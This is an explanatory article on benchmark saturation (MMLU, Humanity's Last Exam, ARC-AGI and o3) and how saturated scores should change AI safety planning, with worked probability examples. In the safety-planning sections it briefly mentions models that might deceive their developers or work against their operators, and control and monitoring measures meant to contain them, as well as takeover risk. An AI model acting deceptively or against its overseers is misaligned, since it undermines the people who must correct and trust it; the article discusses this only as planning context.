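# Benchmark saturation as a trigger for changing AI safety priorities

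## What is a saturated benchmark, and how much should one change a safety plan?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, journalists and officials read them as a record of progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its practical ceiling and the scores no longer separate them. The field has known about saturation since at least April 2023, when Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*.

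AI safety work tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Planners have limited money and staff, and they do not know how long they have before much more powerful systems arrive. When models score near the maximum on a test that its makers expected to last for years, some planners treat the result as a reason to hurry. How much they should change their plans depends largely on how likely the same result would be if the danger were still far off.

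### A question from MMLU

One of the best-known benchmarks is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In one of its high-school mathematics questions, the test-taker must work out how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, choosing from 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends of the list count. Simply subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which is one of the wrong choices.

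*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. In the original set-up, the model assigns a probability to each of the four answer letters, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match the answer key.

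A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, scored 43.9%, while smaller versions did no better than chance. The usual comparison is with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions, which depends heavily on who those people are. Workers without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited through an online marketplace, got 34.5%. For experts, the team estimated 89.8%. They based that estimate on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses where they had no such data.

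A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system could really reach. It is below 100% in practice because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong, so a model can lose marks for correct answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a hand-checked subset of questions that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain some kind of error. The best model scored below 50% on MMLU in 2020. By the middle of 2024, several leading models scored around 88%, only a few points below the practical ceiling.

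### When a benchmark counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, which it approximates with the highest score observed so far. It also turns this definition into a numerical index.

The statistical condition is easy to underrate because a league table ranks one model above another even when the gap between them could be luck. Suppose two models score 92% and 95% on a test with 100 questions. Luck alone can easily produce a gap of that size. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the difference would have to reach about 7 points to meet the usual 95% confidence standard.

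Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. If five models all score about 40%, for example, they may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Saturation and reaching the human baseline are separate events. Models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another, so the benchmark remains useful for comparing them. A benchmark can also saturate before any model matches the experts if many of its questions are faulty.

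Akhtar and colleagues remark in a footnote that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means the task can count as solved, which supports taking benchmarks seriously. But construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is a demanding condition, and the history of language tests gives reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models passed human scores on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, within a year. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about as long. Yet the models remained well below people at understanding language in general, and the team concluded that the tests were missing something important. They created MMLU as a remedy and hoped it would be a lasting target. Stanford HAI's *What are AI Benchmarks?* similarly cautions that benchmarks mislead when models "game" them or when the tasks do not match real-world needs.

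A saturated benchmark also doesn't show how much more a model could do. Two models that both score 95% may differ enormously on harder work. A plateau near the maximum score is therefore no reason for safety planners to be complacent, since capabilities may still be improving quickly.

### What a change of safety priorities involves

A trigger is an observable result that is meant to change a plan. It may be informal, as when a research director reads about a score and reorders next year's projects. An organisation may also write down the trigger and its response in advance, which people in the field call an if-then commitment.

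The plans differ mainly in how soon they assume very powerful AI will arrive. Short-timeline priorities are the safety work people choose if they expect it within a few years, while long-timeline priorities assume it will take a decade or more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. Detailed plans for using existing techniques are worth most in the 2027 world. Outreach to school and college students, support for junior politicians who may one day hold higher office, and slowly building a safety research community in China are worth more in the later worlds.

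Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, set out a plan for the short case in *What’s the short timeline plan?* (2025). He took as plausible an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and among his reasons was that most benchmarks saturate quickly. He did not rest on that alone: he also cited the companies' own forecasts and the absence, as he saw it, of major remaining obstacles. His plan assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety. It relies on better versions of present tools, such as:

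- software that monitors a model's written reasoning and its actions
- security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model
- "control" methods, which limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators.

Foundational research that might take ten years to bear fruit has little place in such a plan.

Other people would put government first. In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, Akash pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan omits work to involve the US government, and sketched an alternative in which officials oversee AI development, restrain the race between companies and improve security. This alternative is emergency policy work, which requires different staff.

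Organisations do make such switches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of two decades on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and partly because the public and politicians had proved more willing to listen. MIRI said in its newsletter that it was increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the most advanced AI work.

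The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a comparable move in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), committing to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It cited the flow of resources into AI and the speed of recent progress. Neither organisation gave a benchmark score as its reason, but general impressions of progress, which scores help to form, influenced both.

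### What a wrong switch costs

If an organisation hurries and the danger turns out to be far off, it loses the slow work it could have done. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this risk. It expected to do little or no new research on careers outside AI, said those areas would become more neglected, and called the decision "taking a bet". In early 2026 it changed its wording on AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it now put more probability on AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The bet may still be good under the longer forecast, but the revision shows how soon the assumption behind such a decision can change.

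A MIRI staff member dissented in the strategy update itself, arguing that research remained the institute's greater advantage beyond the short term. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence while putting people off technical research.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for protecting slow work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). New research fields, doctorates, books and organisations can achieve far more than the effort put into them, but only after years. His example is a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, defining it as AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline, a much smaller loss than the phrase "AI may arrive any year now" suggests. Ord also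 warns that people who predict a specific year and turn out to be wrong may be ignored when the danger does come.

The opposite error is to continue slow work, or return to it, when little time is left, so that the research arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. Hobbhahn's minimum requirements illustrate the danger. If developers have not secured their most capable model, a hostile group can steal it, and if they cannot detect a model that deceives them, they may hand it the safety research on which everything later depends. Waiting for certainty does not avoid the problem. Ord, whose median date is as late as 2038, expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him in August 2026, reported that Ord still could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

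Short-timeline work should not always come first, because some long-timeline work cannot be delayed without loss, as Forethought points out. For example, a research field that needs fifteen years of growth cannot make up the first five by spending twice as much later. People who would always put short-timeline work first argue that there will be time for everything else if the danger fails to appear, which is partly true.

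### From a score to a plan

Anyone who uses a saturated benchmark as a trigger relies on a three-step chain of reasoning. In an invented example, a new model gets nearly full marks on a set of computer-security puzzles.

1. The score has to reflect an ability. The model must be able to find flaws in software it has never seen, rather than recall published solutions or profit from errors in the marking.
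2. The ability has to create a hazard in the world. Somebody must be able to use the model to break into systems that matter, despite passwords, alarms and defenders who may have the same model.
3. The hazard has to call for a different plan. There must be something useful that the planner would do now and would not otherwise have done.

If any of these steps fails, the trigger misfires, and most disputes about benchmarks concern just one step. Leaked questions and heavy spending on a single test run affect whether the score reflects an ability. The difference between an exam and a job, or between knowing biology and making a weapon, affects whether an ability is hazardous.

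The last step, from judging that the hazard is near to changing a plan, gets the least attention. MIRI already expected powerful AI soon when GPT-4 appeared, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, so their plans already accounted for much of the news. Planners who agree about the hazard may also need to do different things. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it happens by 2027, given that humanity keeps control in both cases. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would then have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good, before accounting for how likely each world is. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage that. Funders probably cannot,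 because large sums are hard to spend usefully in a hurry. The estimates are rough, but they show that knowing the hazard is near is not enough to decide who should change plans.

### How much a result should move an estimate

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that some hazardous capability is two years away, and then a benchmark saturates. The new estimate depends on how probable saturation was if the capability is two years away, and how probable saturation was if the capability is not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

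The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A weak test might saturate in 90% of the worlds where the capability is two years away and in 70% of the others, a ratio of 90/70, or 1.29. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 1.29 gives new odds of 0.32, or a probability of about 24%. A strong test might saturate in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. The ratio is then 6, the new odds are 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%.

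| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saturation if the capability is two years away | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of saturation if it is not | 70% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.29 | 6 |
| Estimate before the result | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if the test saturates | 24% | 60% |
| Estimate if it does not saturate | 8% | 10% |

In 20 of 100 imaginary worlds, the capability is two years away, which makes them dangerous. In the other 80, it is not. The weak test saturates in 18 of the dangerous worlds and 56 of the others, so a planner who sees it saturate could be in any of 74 worlds, only 18 of which are dangerous. The strong test saturates in 12 of the dangerous worlds and 8 of the others, so 12 of the 20 worlds where it saturates are dangerous.

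The weak test detects the danger more often, 90% of the time against 60%, but it is still poor evidence because it also saturates so often when there is no danger. Anything that weakens the link between score and hazard adds to these false alarms, such as models memorising the test, or the test measuring a skill that has little to do with causing harm.

Weak results can be combined into stronger evidence if they are independent. Two independent tests with a ratio of 1.29 would together give 1.65, enough to raise a probability from 20% to 29%. But when one new model saturates two similar tests in the same month, the results are not independent. Whatever produced the first high score probably produced the second, so multiplying the ratios would count the same evidence twice.

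### When the estimate is high enough to act

To decide whether to act on an estimate, an organisation has to weigh it against the losses from acting and from not acting. Let C be the loss from acting, including the slow work that the organisation gives up. Suppose that acting prevents a loss of 4C if the hazard is real and achieves nothing if it is not. If the hazard is real with probability p, the expected benefit of acting is p × 4C. This exceeds C when p is above 25%, which is therefore the decision threshold.

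At an estimate of 20%, the planner should not act. After the weak test saturates, the estimate is 24% and the expected benefit of acting is 0.97C, just short of the cost, C. After the strong test saturates, the expected benefit is 2.4C, which is easily enough to justify acting.

More generally, the threshold is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it would avoid. A cheap precaution may therefore be worth taking at a low estimated probability, even if it prevents only part of the loss. Suppose a smaller measure, such as drafting an emergency plan, commissioning a harder test or paying for a security review, costs a tenth of C and avoids a loss of C. Its threshold is 10%, so a planner whose estimate started at 20% should have taken it before any benchmark saturated. A more sceptical planner who started at 8% should take it once the weak test saturates, because that raises the estimate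 to just over 10%. This result can justify a modest precaution, even though it could not justify reorganising an institute. Hobbhahn similarly asked sceptics only to give his short timeline a chance of, say, more than 10%, and argued that this was reason enough to have a plan.

All of these inputs are uncertain, and small differences can change the decision. In the worked example, the weak test misses the threshold by less than a percentage point. If it would saturate in 65% of the safe worlds instead of 70%, the estimate becomes 26% and the planner should act. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much. Past benchmarks can narrow the disagreement, since they show how often tests have saturated while the abilities people feared were still years away.

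## How often do benchmarks saturate, and what replaces them?

About half of the language benchmarks that AI companies commonly report no longer separate the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues scored 60 text-only benchmarks on their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1. They classed 29 as having high or very high saturation (0.7 or above), and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above.

To choose the 60, the team started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Each of these had to appear in at least five reports and have a clear scoring rule and reasonably current results for several models. The team then added some tests to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. The sample therefore covers tests that companies use and advertise, and leaves out the many that never caught on. This makes it suitable for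 studying triggers, since few people would change a safety plan because of an obscure test.

### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. When the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, the index is close to 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the best and fifth-best scores as fractions, s₁ and s₅.
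2. Choose an effective number of questions, m. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the real number, so a test with 400 questions counts as having 20.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of difference that luck alone would typically produce: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
4. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE. The index is exp(−R²).

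The team takes the square root of the number of questions because the tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the actual question counts, the standard errors on the largest tests would be so small that those tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

On a 400-question test where the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%, the standard error of the gap is 0.086, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. If the scores are 30% and 26% instead, the standard error rises to 0.142, R falls to 0.28 and the index rises to 0.92, which counts as very high saturation even though the best model gets 70% of the questions wrong. The index rises because scores near the middle of the scale are noisier than scores near the top, so the same 4-point gap is smaller relative to the noise.

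| Best and fifth-best scores, 400 questions | Index with m = 20 | Index with m = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% and 90% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 30% and 26% | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The choice of m matters even more than the scores do. If all 400 questions count, the gap between 94% and 90% is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and the index drops to about 0.01.

Counting every question also has a drawback, because it can give a low saturation index to a benchmark on which models have almost nothing left to gain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The published index is 0.92, which fits the ordinary meaning of saturation. Counting all 500 questions (m = 500) would lower it to about 0.14, in the study's "low" band.

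### What the word "saturated" covers

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring scores close to the ceiling, but their formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are therefore the ones that no longer distinguish between the leading models, and some of them are far from solved.

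The difference between stagnation and saturation matters to a planner because only a stagnated test can become informative again. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

The total of 29 also depends on the settings. When the team replaced the square root with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the five-band index. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed in either case, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more reliable for ranking tests than for counting saturated ones. Using the full number of questions can never raise a benchmark's index, so that stricter count would be 29 or fewer. "About half" is a fair summary under one reasonable setting.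 Anyone who hears that a particular test is saturated still needs to know the top score and the number of questions.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years), but the trend is not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. They suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any benchmark that stays fixed, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Popularity made no clear difference once they allowed for age.

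The finding about size follows partly from the method, because the formula includes the number of questions. With scores of 94% and 90%, a test with 10,000 questions would have an index of 0.34 instead of 0.80. A larger test separates close competitors better, but it isn't necessarily harder for models to master.

The study found no support for the common expectation that benchmarks last longer when their questions are kept secret, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference and every benchmark had a 48% chance of being saturated, all four private ones would remain unsaturated by chance about 7% of the time. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% standard of significance by this simple count, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The finding is no reason to stop keeping questions secret,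 which also makes it harder for developers to train on them.

The study includes 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 with free-form answers, of similar ages, and the two groups saturate alike. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests showed less saturation than others of comparable age, which makes expert authorship one of the few design choices with some support. The team still treats this result cautiously because the expert-written and crowdsourced tests differ considerably in age overall.

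### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU and its successors show how benchmarks are replaced. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) appeared in November 2023 with science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, and specialists spend half an hour or more on each, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark results. MMLU-Pro followed in 2024, with about 12,000 questions and up to ten answer options instead of MMLU's four.

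By January 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, wrote that high scores on MMLU and GPQA no longer strongly signalled progress. It had worked with the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, to collect a much harder set of questions from specialists around the world. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the questions as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", meaning a broad test of questions with definite answers. The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, replaced "final" with "expert-level".

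| Date | Benchmark | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MMLU | 43.9% |
| November 2023 | GPQA Diamond | 38.8% |
| Mid-2024 | MMLU | about 88% |
| January 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% |
| February 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6% |
| Late 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 87.7% |
| February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | 48.4% |
| Mid-2026 | MMLU-Pro | about 91% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond (1,000 refined questions) | 68% |

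Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low at launch partly by design, because its makers wanted questions that were extremely difficult for existing models. The first jump in scores also involved a change of method. Fortune (2025) reported that the top score rose from roughly 9% to 26.6% with OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can spend up to 30 minutes gathering and combining information. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

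All these scores depend on an answer key with many faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models and a final expert review. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They accepted 668 questions (27%) as published, revised 1,143 (46%) and labelled 689 (28%) uncertain because they could not establish whether those questions were sound.

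The 73% includes questions whose fault may lie in the wording or the worked solution, and uncertain questions, some of which needed expertise that the reviewers lacked, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. With that many errors in the answer key, the highest achievable score on the original exam may be well below 100%.

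HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge. The saturation index for the top three models is about 0.64, which the study's bands would class as moderate. Models still have room to improve on the exam, but much less on reasoning than on knowledge.

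### What comes after a saturated test

The usual replacement for a saturated benchmark is a harder test, and during 2026 the replacements came quickly. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into an overall index of model ability, dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated on 4 September and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond on 27 October. The index now contains nine benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" tests, including MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and several older versions of current tests.

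Many of the new tests use longer tasks that resemble professional work. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, a model must change real software projects and gets credit only if the projects' maintainers would accept the change. When the test launched in October, the best model scored 46%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering chip design, law, biology and other valuable fields, on which the best model scored 12%. A low score on such a test is weak evidence of a model's general level. The best model of 2020 scored nearly 44% on MMLU, yet it was vastly weaker than the models that now score 12% on GDPx.

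Researchers can also keep the tasks easy and mark them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on single attempts, so by the usual measure the test was close to saturated when it was released. Those models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same task. The stricter score may be more useful to safety planners, because it matters to them whether an AI system fails one time in thirty or one time in seven.

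This turnover is a problem for rules that name particular tests. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulators often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go out of date. They think the worst case is a saturated test with known faults, because it can lead people to believe that a question about AI capabilities is settled.

### What such a common event can tell a planner

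An event that happens to about half of all well-known benchmarks cannot by itself mark a special moment. Probability theory puts a limit on how much it can change an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate × (chance of saturation if the danger is near ÷ overall chance of saturation)

The chance in the numerator cannot exceed 100%, so if the overall chance is 48%, the result can multiply an estimate by at most 2.1. A planner who starts at 20% could reach at most 42%, and only if the test was certain to saturate whenever the danger was near. The maximum increase shrinks as saturation becomes more common. If 80% of tests eventually saturate, the same planner's estimate can rise only from 20% to 25%.

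Planners also see many benchmarks at once. In the study, 31 of the 60 were still below the 0.7 line. If each had just a 3% chance of crossing it in a given month, independently of the others, at least one would cross in about 61% of months, so anyone who treated each crossing as a warning would be on alert most of the time.

A planner who knows nothing else about a benchmark can start from the 48% figure. Someone with good reason to think a particular benchmark would be very hard to saturate should start with a lower figure, and would then learn more if it did saturate. A dramatic name is not a good reason to start lower. "Humanity's Last Exam" cautions, in a passage that the University of Sydney (2026) quotes, that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

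### Is saturation getting faster?

The speed at which a benchmark saturates is informative even if the fact that it saturates is not. Nearly every test may saturate eventually, but few should do so within months if progress is slow. In a hypothetical case, a hard new test has a 30% chance of saturating within a year if a dangerous capability is two years away, and a 10% chance if it is not. Saturation within a year would then raise a 20% estimate that the capability is two years away to 43%, because the likelihood ratio is 3. The trend in saturation times is therefore important.

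Some researchers regard it as obvious that benchmarks now saturate faster. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that early image-recognition tests drove progress for years and that the cycle now lasts months, but it offers no measurements of the cycle. It recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and considers one that starts at 80% already useless.

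MMLU and GPQA Diamond are the best direct comparison available because their scores covered almost the same range. The best MMLU score took nearly four years to rise from 44% in 2020 to about 88% by mid-2024. The best score on GPQA Diamond, which has harder questions, rose from 39% to 88% in about two years. Both times are upper limits because the dates show when somebody recorded a score, so the real difference may be smaller.

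The age figures from Akhtar and colleagues offer weaker evidence that newer benchmarks are saturating faster than older ones did. About 43% of the benchmarks under two years old were already saturated. If every generation had saturated at that pace, more than 80% of those over five years old should be saturated by now, but only 54.5% are. The same pattern would appear if some benchmarks resist saturation indefinitely, or if the published rankings for old benchmarks omit recent models, as the team says many do.

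Artificial Analysis's changes to its index also suggest that benchmarks are being replaced faster. The company released the fourth version in January 2026 and revised it on 4 September, 7 September and 27 October. It attributed the first revision to the speed of recent progress, but it had also held back updates during several major model launches, so some of these changes were delayed from earlier.

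Other cases do not fit a steady decline in how long benchmarks last. Models passed the human score on GLUE in about a year, before MMLU existed. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Twenty-one months after its release, the top score on its refined version was 68%. Overall, models seem to be improving on comparable tests faster than they did in the early 2020s, but the evidence is a handful of cases. Measuring the trend properly would require continuous records of leaderboard scores, which Akhtar and colleagues list as future work.

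Even a good record of when benchmarks saturate would reflect the choices of test makers as well as the progress of models. For example, CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. At its launch in 2026, seven leading models solved 30 of the questions in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40. The best model scores 72% on those. If it also solved the 30 easier ones, it would score 84% on the full set, which would look saturated sooner.

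Forecasts help with this difficulty because forecasters can take a test's starting level into account. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best model scored 8.3%, and the test's makers wrote that models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science reported that the record stood at 48.4% in mid-February 2026. The score had risen almost sixfold in about a year, but this was roughly what the makers had said could happen, so anyone who shared their expectation had little reason to change a plan when the result came in.

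## What did OpenAI's o3 score on ARC-AGI show in December 2024?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that language models had done poorly on for five years. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, scored 5%. o3's result surprised even the people who ran the test, whereas scores on Humanity's Last Exam later rose roughly as its makers had forecast. That surprise makes o3's result one of the best cases for treating a benchmark score as a reason to change plans.

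### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts. In an easy example from *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), each grid is three cells by three with one grey cell in every row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of that row in the answer. Language models normally receive the grids as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour.

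François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the system copes with something new. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he designed ARC to measure that.

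As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. The 1,000 puzzles fall into four groups:

- 400 easy public puzzles for training, which teach the format
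- 400 harder public puzzles, which developers use to check their own progress
- 100 semi-private puzzles for commercial models, which run on company servers and could therefore leak the questions
- 100 private puzzles for competition entries that run without an internet connection.

Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models did very badly for years, and GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. The best competition entry that year, a program that tried huge numbers of possible rules, reached 20%. The competition record was 33% by the end of 2023 and rose to 55.5% during 2024, short of the 85% needed to win the grand prize.

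### What o3 scored

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, tested o3 on the semi-private puzzles at two levels of computing power. It published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with cost estimates it has since revised.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
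| Text generated | 33.5 million tokens | 5.7 billion tokens |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle (December 2025 prices) | $26 | $4,560 |

A sample is one independent attempt at the puzzle. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstract reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that she understood the final answer to be the most common one. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Dividing the totals by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the model did not reason for longer per attempt in the larger run. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power to make more attempts, and it scored 12 percentage points higher.

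With only 100 puzzles, luck alone could move the higher score by 6 or 7 points in either direction, so the test can't establish that o3's true success rate was above the 85% prize threshold. It clearly shows that o3 improved on GPT-4o.

### Facts missing from the headline

OpenAI trained the tested version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. This was allowed, since the training puzzles exist to show solvers what to expect, and memorising the rules of those 300 would not solve hidden puzzles that follow different rules. But practice with similar puzzles can still help, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much this training had raised the score.

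Much cheaper programs had also come close to o3's score. ARC Prize said in its announcement that pooling the answers of a large number of entries from its competition on Kaggle could score 81% on the private puzzles. Each entry could use only about $10 of computing power, and the best single one scored 55.5%. The comparison is inexact because o3 was tested on a different set, the semi-private puzzles. Still, the pooled result shows that a score above 80% did not require a general-purpose model. o3 was the first general-purpose model to score that high, and it set records in programming and mathematics the same week.

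ARC Prize changed its cost estimate for the larger run twice, although the amount of text stayed the same. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, used the price of OpenAI's earlier o1 model, $60 per million tokens. At that price, 5.7 billion tokens cost $342,000, or $3,420 per puzzle, which is close to ARC Prize's original estimate of about $3,000. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, and its estimate rose to about $30,000 per puzzle. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, said o1-pro was a closer match for the computing power involved, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per puzzle. These estimates all use list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different. At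 any of these prices, o3 was far more expensive than people, who solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

OpenAI never released the model that ARC Prize had tested, now known as o3-preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 used less computing power per question and was adjusted for use in chat products. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium setting. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles. Since the model, the computing power and the training all changed together, it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop from 75.7%.

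No model with near-human scores on ARC was publicly available in April 2025, although the headline might have led a planner to expect one soon. One was available by December.

### How people read the result

Chollet and his colleagues had argued in their report on the 2024 competition that progress towards AGI stalled between 2020 and early 2024 because larger models memorised more without getting better at new problems. Chollet publicly changed his mind after testing o3, calling it "a genuine breakthrough" and writing that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

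He also denied that o3 was AGI. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy, including about 9% of the public set in the larger run. Early tests suggested it might score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Chollet expected the price of performance like o3's to fall dramatically over the following months and years, and he advised readers to plan for AI that could compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

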